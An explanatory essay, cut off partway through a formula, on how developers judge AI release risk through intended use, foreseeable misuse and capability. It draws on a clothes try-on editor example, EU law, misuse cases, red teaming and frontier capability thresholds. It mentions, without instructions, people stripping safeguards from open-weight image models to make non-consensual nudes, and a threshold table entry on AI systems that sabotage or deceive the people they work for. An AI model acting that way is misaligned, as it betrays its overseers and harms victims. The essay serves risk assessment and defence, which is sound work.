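# Intended use, foreseeable misuse and capability: how developers judge the risk of releasing an AI tool

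## What are intended use, foreseeable misuse and capability?

Engineers and lawyers distinguish between intended use, foreseeable misuse and capability when they judge what could go wrong with an AI tool. Intended use is what the developer means the tool to be used for. Foreseeable misuse is the harmful use that other people can be expected to make of it. Capability is what the underlying software can do, which is usually more than anyone has yet tried. The distinction matters because a tool whose purpose looks harmless can have abilities that look dangerous.

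A clothes shop might put a small image editor on its website so that a shopper can upload a photo of herself, pick a coat, and see herself wearing it. Google offers a tool like this to shoppers in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that it uses an image-generation model that accounts for how the material folds and stretches across the person's body. To do that, the model has to replace the clothed part of a photo with a plausible picture of something else. Someone who got hold of such a model could also use it to make a fake nude image of the person in the photo.

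People already use image models this way on a large scale. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the abuse from 2017 to 2025. In December 2017, users of the forum site Reddit made dozens of fake nudes of famous women with a face-swapping model. In December 2025, users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok generate thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. The early models took expertise to run, but now a person with no technical skill can make such an image from one photo in minutes. The women in the pictures suffer psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm, and some withdraw from online life for fear of harassment.

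### The terms, applied to the clothes editor

Capability is what someone can make a model or tool do, whether or not its maker intended it. The editor's capabilities include putting a coat on a shopper, and also making the fake nude if the model inside it can produce one after some tampering. Capability depends more on a model's training data than on its label. DeepNude, an "undressing" app of 2019, could not generate images of men because its maker had trained it only on images of women. But a developer cannot safely assume that a model lacks an ability because someone filtered its training data. Ding and colleagues point to research in which models could still produce sexual images of children after such filtering.

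Intended use is the use the developer has in mind and states, including who will use the tool and under what conditions. For the editor, that might be an adult shopper editing her own photo with garments from the shop's catalogue.

Foreseeable misuse is a use outside the intended one that a reasonable developer could expect from ordinary human behaviour. A shopper who puts a ridiculous hat on a friend's picture without asking misuses the editor mildly, while a teenager who tries to make an undressed picture of a classmate misuses it gravely. A developer who has followed the news since 2017 could expect both. A misuse can be foreseeable without being frequent. The developer considers how often it happens and how badly it hurts people afterwards, when estimating risk, which both EU law and product-safety guidance define as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

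The remaining two terms are toy application and deployed harmful use. A toy application is a small demonstration or hobby use that shows a capability under easy conditions with little at stake, such as a student's weekend project that changes the colour of a shirt in a photo of the student. A deployed harmful use harms real people and has everything it needs to work outside a demonstration. For businesses that sell fake nudes, Ding and colleagues sort the technologies involved into 11 categories, only three of which (training datasets, models and the interfaces built on them) are for making the image. The rest include distribution channels, search engines, app stores and payment processors. But a teenager with a classmate's photo needs only a working interface and a group chat, so how much must be added to a toy application before it can do harm depends heavily on the kind of harm.

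### How EU law defines purpose and misuse

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, turns two of these ideas into legal terms. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 3*, defines "intended purpose" at point 12 as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the setting and conditions the provider has in mind. Under the definition, that intention is established by the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation, not by what the developer privately hoped. If the shop's adverts show the editor being used on photos of strangers, that is evidence of its intended purpose.

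A "provider" can be a company or a single person, and can charge for the tool or give it away. The Act ties making a tool available on the market to commercial activity, but the tool's price does not determine whether the activity is commercial.

Point 13 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that is out of line with the intended purpose but could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the tool's interaction with other systems, AI or not. A provider of the clothes editor would therefore have to consider both a shopper's prank and another program that feeds the editor thousands of photos. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, but the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* leaves both points unchanged.

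Google's help page for its try-on tool is a fair example of the documents a regulator would read. It describes the tool's purpose as giving shoppers a general sense of how an item might look on them. Google tells users to upload only photos of themselves or photos they have permission to use, and not to upload photos of children. The tool does not work with lingerie, swimwear or accessories. Some of these restrictions surely address misuse that Google foresaw, but others, such as the one on accessories, may reflect what the model does badly.

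The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain when a provider can exclude uses from a system's intended purpose under the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, which are subject to extra duties. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, presentation or positioning of the product promote those uses. If a provider presents a tool as good for nearly anything, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses unless the provider limits the tool's use consistently across all its materials. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do.

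The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. The EU also wrote separate rules for sexual deepfake tools in 2026. Still, the Commission's reading blurs Article 3's sharp line between intended purpose and misuse, which by definition falls outside that purpose. If a provider describes a tool vaguely enough, a foreseeable harmful use can count as part of its intended purpose, and the tool's capability helps determine whether it does. For the clothes shop, "try our garments on your own photo" is a much safer description than "edit any picture of anyone".

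### Where the ideas come from

Intended use and foreseeable misuse are old ideas in product safety. A chair is made for sitting on, but its designer can expect people to stand on it to change light bulbs. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, tells the people who write international safety standards to plan for both. It defines foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The wording goes back at least to the Guide's 1999 edition, which the online technical dictionary Electropedia cites as its source in *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013). Machinery makers in the EU have a similar duty. Their risk analysis starts from the intended use and must also cover faults and predictable misuse, according to KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from a German body on workplace safety standards.

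Guide 51 also ranks the ways to reduce risk. Safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user, which must never replace the other two. This is because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. In the clothes editor, a model that can only place garments from the catalogue would be safe design, and a filter that rejects certain photos would be a guard. A rule against uploading other people's pictures would be information, and many small tools ship with only a rule like this.

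Unlike the AI Act's definition, the Guide's also covers products that come with no information. Their intended use is whatever "generally understood patterns of usage" suggest. This would matter to a hobbyist who uploads an image model with an empty description page.

Guide 51 fits AI imperfectly. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This covers part of what a fake nude does to its victim, but not the damage to her reputation. The guide singles out users who are children, older people or people with disabilities, and they are mostly at risk of hurting themselves. Its definition of foreseeable misuse doesn't exclude malice, but the guide doesn't seem designed for cases where a user sets out to hurt someone else.

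The practice of judging a product's purpose from its documents comes from medical-device law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) defines a device's intended purpose in words very close to the AI Act's, based on the label, the instructions, the sales materials and the clinical evaluation. That purpose determines whether the law applies at all. The law firm Covington (2012) described a case about a Dutch company that sold cognitive-science researchers an instrument for recording electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, and intended no medical use. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that products without an intended medical purpose fall outside the medical-device rules, whatever they can measure.

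But courts also consider what a product can do. In July 2026 the same court considered blank patient wristbands whose advertising mentioned medication errors. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), a product counts as a medical device only if its maker states a medical purpose and the product is objectively capable of serving one. The wristbands failed both tests. The law firm also warns that deleting the medical language from a real medical device will not take it outside the rules.

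American law puts more weight on conduct. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use by the "objective intent" of those responsible for a product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can include the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution, as well as anything the firm has said. But a firm does not "intend" an unapproved use of an approved device merely because it knows that doctors use it that way. A similar test would work well for image tools. Some "nudifier" apps offer to place the person in the photo in sexual positions, and that feature would show a sexual purpose even if the label called the app a fashion product.

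The concept of capability has different origins, in export control and the oversight of research. Governments call goods "dual-use" when they have both civilian and military uses, and their control lists describe these goods largely by technical performance. A night-vision component, for example, can go into a wildlife camera or a weapon sight. When US officials decide whether to license its export, they consider the destination, the quantity and a score calculated from the component's performance. Government officials also treated early PlayStation 2 consoles as dual-use goods, because fast image processing is useful in missile guidance as well as in games. Biologists use a related term, "dual-use research of concern", for research that is meant to benefit people but that others could easily use to cause harm.

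The AI Act uses both approaches. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, so it has no single intended use.

### The model, the product and the form of release

The clothes editor is a product, and the part that generates pictures is a model. A model is a trained program, in practice a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A product combines a model with everything the user meets, such as a web page, filters, account rules and instructions. The two often have different makers. The AI Act calls a company that builds a model into its own system a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or somebody else's. A small clothes shop would almost certainly use somebody else's model.

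A product can therefore have a much narrower range of uses than the model it runs on. Google's try-on tool lets US users create a digital version of themselves from a selfie. It uses Nano Banana, an image model that is not specific to shopping, and adds checks and limits. Google's general chatbot, Gemini, has fewer of these. Ding and colleagues cite reporting by the magazine WIRED that people had used both Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to strip women in photos down to bikinis. A shop can truthfully tell its customers that its editor will not do this, even though the underlying model still can. The shop also has no control over what other customers of the same model build.

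Developers choose how to release a tool as well as how to design it. The four main forms of release differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| Release form | Who can use the tool | What the developer can still do | The clothes editor in this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer's own staff | Watch every use, change the tool, switch it off | Shop staff dress one hired model in the whole catalogue |
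| Vetted users | People or firms the developer has checked | Refuse applicants, monitor use, end access | A few retailers use the editor under contract |
| Public service | Anyone, through a website, app or programming interface | Filter requests and results, suspend accounts | Any shopper uploads a photo |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Publish a new version, but not retrieve old copies | Strangers run the image model on their own computers and can remove its safeguards |

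A developer can release the product in one form and the model in another, for example by running the editor as a public service and publishing the model's weights. A tool kept in-house can still fall under the AI Act, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use.

People have used both public services and open-weight models to make abusive images. When X users used Grok, a public service, to make such images of women and girls, its owner could change it afterwards. A developer that releases a model's weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Ding and colleagues report that people have altered open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux into tens of thousands of variants designed to produce intimate images without consent, mostly of women. The AI Act defines "recall" as measures to get a system returned,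 taken out of service or disabled, but it is hard to see how anyone would recall a file from thousands of private computers.

Before release, the shop, or whoever makes its model, has to answer three questions: what the editor is for, what else people will do with it, and what it can do. The developer decides the first, and then has to make the adverts and instructions match. The second requires knowledge of how people behave, including people who aren't the shop's customers. Only tests can answer the third, and if the weights will be public, the tests have to cover the model with its safeguards removed. Considering only the intended use would lead the shop to release the editor without further checks, while considering only capability might stop it from ever releasing an image tool.

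## How can a developer work out which uses are foreseeable?

Developers can predict many misuses of a tool before anyone has used it. They go through its functions one at a time and ask who else would want them, and for what. The procedure has six steps, some from software engineering and some from guidance for AI developers:

1. State the intended use and the intended users.
2. List the tool's capabilities without mentioning that use.
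3. Ask who would want each capability for something else, with what skill and motive.
4. Write each plausible misuse down as a short story, called a misuse case.
5. Ask what another builder could add to the tool.
6. Record what remains unknown.

### Stating the use and listing the capabilities

The developer first describes the tool's normal use. *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* (Sindre and Opdahl, 2001) explains that a system with no uses can't be misused. For the clothes editor, the description could be "an adult shopper edits a photo of herself on the shop's website, with garments from the catalogue, one picture at a time".

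The standard place for such statements is the model card, a short document that accompanies an AI model, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It lists the model's intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. The shop could list photos of children and photos of other people as out of scope.

The shop can also use the statement to find misuses before it has thought about the model, by considering how somebody could break each condition. The user may be fourteen, the photo may show her sister, or a program may be sending thousands of photos at a time without anyone visiting the website.

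The list of capabilities should leave shopping out. "Shows customers how a coat would look" is a purpose. The editor's capabilities are more like these:

- find the outline of a person's body in an ordinary photo
- erase clothing and invent a plausible picture of what is behind or beneath it
- draw a chosen garment on the person while keeping the face recognisable
- do all this in seconds, at almost no cost
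- collect and store photos of customers

It is harder to list the capabilities of a model that nobody has built yet. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), guidance for AI developers from the US standards agency NIST, recommends looking at "proxy models", similar models already in use. The developer finds out how useful they are for harmful tasks, how often people misuse them and how well their safeguards hold, then notes how the planned model will differ. If a less capable model already poses a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new one. The shop has plenty of proxies, and the history of abuse that Ding and colleagues traced leaves little doubt that its list of capabilities should include "erase clothing and invent what is beneath".

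NIST's guidance is voluntary and covers only large general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters. A clothes editor might well run on a smaller model, but the method works at any size, and fake intimate images are among the harms NIST names. NIST (2025) invited comments on this second draft until 15 March 2025. The guidance has probably remained a draft, because an overview of the agency's AI work by NIST (2026) lists three later documents in the same series but leaves this one out.

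### Who would want each capability for something else?

Sindre and Opdahl's method includes a "misuser profile", which describes the person behind a misuse. That person may act by accident or on purpose, and deliberate misuse may require inside access or great technical skill. The profile should be as specific as possible, because a name like "competitor" suggests a motive that "attacker" doesn't. NIST also wants developers to consider how many such people there may be. It points out that one capability can need several profiles, since a criminal group and a government might make different use of the same ability to find software flaws.

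| Capability of the editor | Who else might want it | Motive | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a chosen garment on a person | A friend playing a joke | Amusement | None |
| Draw a chosen garment on a person | A fraudster who wants to appear in a uniform | Money | Little |
| Erase clothing and invent what is beneath | A teenager with a classmate's photo | Humiliating her, impressing friends | None, if the website allows it |
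| Erase clothing and invent what is beneath | A seller of fake nudes | Money | Enough to run the model without the website |
| Store customers' photos | An employee who can open the files | Curiosity, sexual interest | None |

The teenager and the seller want the same capability, but the shop would have to stop them in different ways. A filter on the website might be enough to stop the teenager, but if the model's weights were public, the seller would bypass the website and its filter. Anyone who thinks only about nudity could easily overlook the fraudster. The shop can probably ignore him if it sells dresses, but not if it sells security guards' uniforms. The employee needs only the photos that the editor collects, not the model.

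### Writing the misuse cases

Software engineers plan a program by writing "use cases", short accounts of what it does for its users. Sindre and Opdahl adapted this into the "misuse case", a completed sequence of actions that ends in a loss for the organisation or for someone else with a stake in the system. In their main example, a crook steals the password of an online shop's operator. The misuse case records what makes this possible (the operator can log on over the network), the worst outcome (the crook keeps the operator's powers and nobody catches her) and who loses. The shop could lose its customers' confidence, and the customers could lose privacy and perhaps money.

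One misuse case for the clothes editor might look like this, in a shortened version of the same template:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Sexualise a classmate's photo |
| Misuser | A teenager with no technical skill |
| Path | Uploads her photo as if it were his own, gets a revealing picture, shares it in a group chat |
| What must be true | The editor accepts photos of other people, and the model will draw a revealing result |
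| Worst outcome | The picture spreads through the school and nobody can get it back |
| Who loses | The classmate, and to a much smaller degree the shop |
| Wanted guarantee | The editor never returns a sexualised picture of anyone |

The most useful field is "what must be true", because the shop can block this misuse by making either condition false. But Sindre and Opdahl advise against choosing the defence at this point, because they think requirements should state what the customer does not want to happen and leave the method of prevention to design. A team that starts by choosing filters may never write down what those filters are meant to prevent.

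The teenager follows almost the same steps as an honest shopper. He uploads a photo, chooses something and looks at the result. Sindre and Opdahl anticipated this when they wrote that many threats can "largely be achieved by using that system's normal functionality". This overlap makes simple rules hard to write. For example, the shop can't block every edit that shows more skin than the original photo, because a shopper who uploads a picture of herself in a winter coat may want to try on a summer dress.

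Misuse cases can also be pointless. *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases* (Dashti and Radomirović, 2018) criticises "orphan" misuse cases, which have no connection to anything the system is meant to do. If engineers have to imagine every possible attack, they get stuck and copy well-known ones from a list. The clothes shop could write "hackers break into the server", but that applies to any business with a website and would teach the shop nothing about its editor.

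Dashti and Radomirović start from the system's own functions to find possible misuses. One of their examples is a political party's website that refuses to register the same email address twice. Anyone can enter a public figure's address and, if an error message appears, conclude that this person has an account and probably sympathises with the party. The site can fix this by sending its answer to the email address instead of showing it on the screen. But a stranger could then use the form to send unwanted emails to anyone, so the site also has to limit how many it sends to each address.

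The clothes shop would have the same kind of problem. Suppose it asks each shopper for a live selfie, to check that the uploaded photo is really of her. This would make the teenager's misuse harder, but it would also give the shop verified faces to go with the photos, which makes the employee with access to the files more dangerous. The shop could delete the selfies after each check, but then it would have less evidence if a victim complained. Dashti and Radomirović say that engineers can't settle such trade-offs alone and have to present the options and their drawbacks to everyone with a stake in the system.

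There is little evidence on how well misuse cases work in practice. The thesis *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* studied one software team through workshops and interviews. It found the method easy to learn and use and reported good results, but a study of one team can't show whether misuse cases predict what people later do.

### What another builder could add

NIST warns that a product can inherit misuse risks from the model inside it, and that the product developer's choices also affect the risk.

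In the first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a "threat profile" consisted of a capability, a person who might abuse it and the malicious task they might accomplish. The 2025 draft replaces the single task with a chain of tasks, and the developer considers how much the model helps with each. For the seller of fake nudes, the chain might be to find photos, make the images, reach buyers and collect the money. The clothes editor could help only with making the images, but seeing the whole chain helps the developer consider which other tasks somebody might connect the editor to.

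Access to other tools matters most. If a builder gives the image model to an AI agent that can browse the web and send messages, the combined system could also find the photos and deliver the results. This would leave a person with much less to do, even though the model itself would be no more capable.

Most additions will be less dramatic, and the people who make them will usually mean well. A retailer that licenses the editor might add a text box so that shoppers can ask for "something shorter", which would mean they were no longer limited to the catalogue. A marketing firm might connect the editor to a customer database and send people pictures of themselves in clothes they never asked to try on. If the weights are public, a hobbyist might retrain the model on swimwear, which the shop had deliberately left out.

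*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, lists identifying "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses" among the minimum steps for a developer. It assigns each task to organisations that have enough information or ability to do something useful, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. For the clothes editor, the model's maker would test what the model does without filters, since the shop may have no way to. The shop would study its customers, and would have to examine its own text box because nobody else in the supply chain knows it exists.

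### Recording what remains unknown

By now the shop has a list of things it doesn't know, which may include whether the model can produce nudity once someone removes the safeguards, how many shoppers will upload pictures of other people, and whether the shop's filter works as well on teenagers as on adults. Barrett and colleagues recommend tracking important risks even when nobody can measure them yet. NIST wants developers to judge how uncertain their forecasts are, based on how much the new model differs from its proxies and how good the evidence on those proxies is. If a developer can't rule out that the model will need stronger safeguards, it should consider testing the model more often during development. The largest AI companies also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have committed to act.

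The record is more useful if it lists, for each unknown, who will investigate it, by when, and what result would change the plan. "Misuse is possible" gives nobody a task, so a better entry would be "Before launch, Anna tests the filter on 500 photos of dressed adults and shop mannequins, and we delay if it misses more than five." The shop still has to decide whether five is too many.

### How well do developers foresee harm?

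Most developers who share models publicly write down very little about risk. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face, a website where companies and hobbyists publish AI models. In July 2024 it held 765,973 model repositories, of which 461,181 had a model card. They found sections on risks, limitations, misuse or similar topics in 64,116 cards (14%). About 85% of these sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of all model cards, described any risk.

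Many developers had also copied their risk sections from other cards. After removing the copies, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards with original risk sections. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract each risk as a short phrase, and its results matched those of human readers on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. Software and then the researchers merged phrases that meant the same thing, which left 2,863 distinct risks. The share of cards with a risk section was 17% in 2022 and showed no sign of rising over time.

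The researchers then compared the risks developers described with reported harms. They used GPT-4o again to sort the developers' risks into seven categories, along with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports of harm involving AI. For this comparison they put the copied text back in, which gave 37,401 mentions of risk.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
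|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 2% |

Developers wrote a lot about how a model might fail, and very little about what people might do with a model that works. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one of them, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The catalogue lists a risk that could lead to this, "outputs realistic faces", from the card of a text-to-video model. This describes only a capability, and the developer hadn't gone on to ask who would want realistic faces, or why.

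The gap between 4% and 22% is large, but it is only a rough guide to how well developers foresee misuse. The figures are shares of two different collections, so they don't show how likely any harm is. The incident database depends on journalists, who are surely more likely to report a deepfake scam than a model that mislabels photos of birds. A risk section that thousands of developers have copied is also counted thousands of times. Model cards contain only what developers chose to publish, and some companies may analyse misuse in private, while others may not want to advertise it. The study is therefore stronger evidence of poor documentation than of poor foresight. Still, an empty risk section gives the people who build on a model no information about its risks.

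### Hindsight and the limits of imagination

Incidents look more predictable after they have happened, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended rated that outcome as more likely than those who weren't told did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

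The same thing happens with "outputs realistic faces". To someone who has just read about the scam in Canada, the phrase looks like a warning that the developer ignored. Before the scam, it could equally have suggested film dubbing or video games. Rao and colleagues themselves call the description too broad and vague to help anyone prevent harm. Anyone judging the developer fairly would have to ask what it could have known at the time. Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a harm was foreseeable.

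Dated records of risk assessments help because nobody can improve them in hindsight. NIST suggests that developers document how earlier assessments compare with what the models did in the world. A developer who does this for a few releases will learn which kinds of misuse it tends to miss.

Developers who try to list a tool's foreseeable uses will probably miss some every time. They know the tool too well to use it wrongly by accident, and few of them have much in common with a fraudster or a bored teenager. More effort from the same people won't fix that, so they need outside help.

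User testing is the cheapest way to find foreseeable uses. If the shop watches thirty shoppers try a prototype, one of them may well upload a photo of her boyfriend, a film star or her daughter within the first hour. The shop would learn a lot about careless misuse but less about malice, because people behave better when someone is watching. To find malicious uses, developers employ red teams, people whose job is to attack or misuse the tool. NIST recommends comparing the team's skills, time and resources with those of a real misuser, and making the team's task easier if it is less well equipped.

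NIST notes that it may be unethical for red teams to imitate a misuser realistically, for example by making intimate images of people who haven't agreed to it. Testers can use a substitute task, but it should be at least as easy as the real harm, because failing at a harder task would tell them very little. If the shop's testers can't get the editor to undress a mannequin, that is some evidence that a teenager couldn't use it to undress a classmate.

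Outside experts bring knowledge that the developer lacks. NIST suggests letting them experiment freely with unfinished versions of a model. For the clothes editor, someone from a helpline for victims of image abuse would probably be more useful than another machine-learning engineer. But experts overlook some risks too. Rao and colleagues also sorted 967 risks from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection drawn mostly from academic work. Malicious use made up 17% of these, much closer to its share of incidents than the developers' 4%. The repository was further off than the developers on misinformation, which made up 6% of its risks but 13% of incidents. Social, economic and environmental harm made up 18% of its risks but only 4% of incidents, though Rao and colleagues argue that such harms take longer to appear and seldom make the news.

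Incident databases contain misuses that neither developers nor experts thought of, but only after someone has been hurt. They are most useful for a tool like the clothes editor, because people have abused similar tools for years, and least useful for a new capability. They are also incomplete. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) presents the findings of a May 2026 meeting where more than 400 participants discussed how to handle incidents with very advanced AI, including harm from misuse. It still lists sharing information about incidents as future work. For now, a small clothes shop would learn about most incidents from the news.

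## Should risk be judged by what a tool is for or by what it can do?

A tool can look safe if judged by its intended uses but dangerous if judged by its capabilities, as the clothes editor does, so its developer has to decide which matters more. The companies that build the most capable AI models have the same problem with more at stake. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, could help a hospital repair its computers or help a criminal break into them.

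### The case for judging by use

The same ability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, give the example of a model that occasionally makes mistakes when summarising documents. Someone who reads its summary of a film review might waste an evening, while relying on its summary of a contract could lead someone to agree to terms she has never seen. The model makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases, so testing the model alone can't show which use is riskier.

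Piorkowski and colleagues, who work at IBM, call their approach "usage governance". They describe use as "the primary determinant of possible risks", and think developers should interpret any flaw in a model in light of what people use the model for. The distinction between a model and its use mattered less when developers built a separate model for each problem, such as approving loans or spotting tumours, because anyone who checked the model was also checking its use. A general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs, so checking the model no longer means checking its use.

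The IBM researchers divide an AI system into six parts, each with its own risks. Three describe the job: the general area (such as hiring), the specific use (analysing videos of job interviews) and the context (who runs the analysis and who sees the results). The other three are the training data, the model and the prompt. If a company starts sending its interview analyses to other firms, the context changes and new risks appear, although the model is the same. The division also saves work, because a company that already knows a model's flaws can move it to a new job and assess only what has changed.

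Some laws also regulate tools according to what they are used for. New York City requires a bias audit for automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote, whether the tool is a simple scoring program or a very advanced model.

The case for judging risk by use is strongest for accidents. The person summarizing a film review and the person summarizing a contract both want a correct summary and differ only in how much they lose if it is wrong. Piorkowski and colleagues write much less about people who want to do harm, though they note that misuse matters more when members of the public write part of the prompt. They also admit that it is hard to specify how a use determines the risks, because general-purpose models have so many uses. They demonstrate their method on one example and a small set of risks, which shows how it works but not how many real harms it would catch.

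### The case for judging by capability

A general-purpose model has no single use to judge, as Boine and Rolnick (2023) argued in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The Commission's first proposal, from April 2021, relied heavily on a system's intended purpose, which helped determine whether the system was high-risk and therefore which safety requirements applied. But ten months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-3, one of the best language models of its time, which had no intended purpose. Lawmakers recognised the gap after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and added rules for general-purpose systems. Boine and Rolnick argue that these rules fit poorly into a text "entirely built around end uses and intended purposes".

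Boine and Rolnick trace the problem to the kind of software that lawmakers had in mind. A famous example was COMPAS, which American judges and probation officers used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend, based on facts such as age and number of earlier arrests. It did one job, and the public argued about whether it treated Black defendants fairly. It makes sense to start from purpose when judging the risk of a program like that. Boine and Rolnick were writing about a bill that later changed, and the final Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities. Their paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it explains how one law came to judge risk by both purpose and capability.

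Even when a tool has a purpose, its developer chooses how to describe that purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines would stop a provider from excluding risky uses in the small print while advertising them elsewhere. But a provider that keeps its documents consistent can still state a very narrow purpose for a very capable model.

People who cause deliberate harm also ignore a tool's stated purpose. The shop built its editor for coats, but that doesn't stop the teenager from using it on a classmate's photo. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review, concludes that decision-makers have to look beyond intended uses. It also describes the existing methods for anticipating misuse as immature and reports that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. This is a reason to start from capability, because a developer who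 can't predict every misuse can still test what the model could do for a determined misuser before anyone has tried.

### How capability thresholds work

The largest AI companies have built their safety policies on this reasoning. Each policy contains capability thresholds, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared.

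Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how the company sets capability thresholds. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to a severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to cause that harm. It also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn staff before a model reaches a capability threshold. Staff try to test each model with the extra tools and computing power that other people are likely to add, and they judge it as if it had no safeguards, so even a good filter can't keep it below a threshold. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company develops safeguards, and an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

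The policies change often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three main ones, but the company was still applying it in September 2026. DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, adding lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the three companies' thresholds that same month, using slightly older versions of the DeepMind and Anthropic policies. DeepMind's cyber threshold has the same wording in the older version and in version 3.1.

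| Policy | Subject | What a model has to reach | What the threshold measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Cyberattacks | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Ability |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Cyberattacks | It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many of them unaided | Ability |
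| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks | It helps attackers enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm |
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapons | It can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Help to a particular kind of person |
| Anthropic | AI systems that might sabotage the people they work for | It is "highly relied on", has wide access to sensitive assets, and has some ability to act alone and deceive | Use and ability together |

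The table lists no cyber threshold for Anthropic because the company has none. Its 2025 policy listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and its February 2026 rewrite of the policy dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests its models for cyberattack abilities but has not committed to act on a particular result. The changes that Anthropic (2026) lists for the next three versions did not restore the category.

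The companies also differ in what they promise to do once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's first policy set required safeguards for each level of ability and committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, so a threshold is now partly a recommendation to other developers. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

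OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is a clear example of a threshold in use. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI responded to that possibility by tightening security, monitoring the model's work for dangerous actions, and pausing internal Astra projects that didn't meet the new rules.

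OpenAI gave the evidence for its final judgement in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and during the test it found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release, with stronger safeguards, on 3 September.

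All of this evidence is about what Astra can do. To decide that it had reached Critical, OpenAI did not need to estimate how many people would use it for attacks, how many would succeed, or what the damage would cost.

### One model can cross one threshold and not the other

DeepMind's cyber threshold does depend on such estimates, because it is based on the harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's cyber thresholds have no such baseline. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without reaching DeepMind's.

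Their formula for expected harm shows how. For one type of attack, the expected harm in a year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, multiplied by the damage from each success:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that a model adds is the result with the model minus the result without it, summed over all the types of attack.

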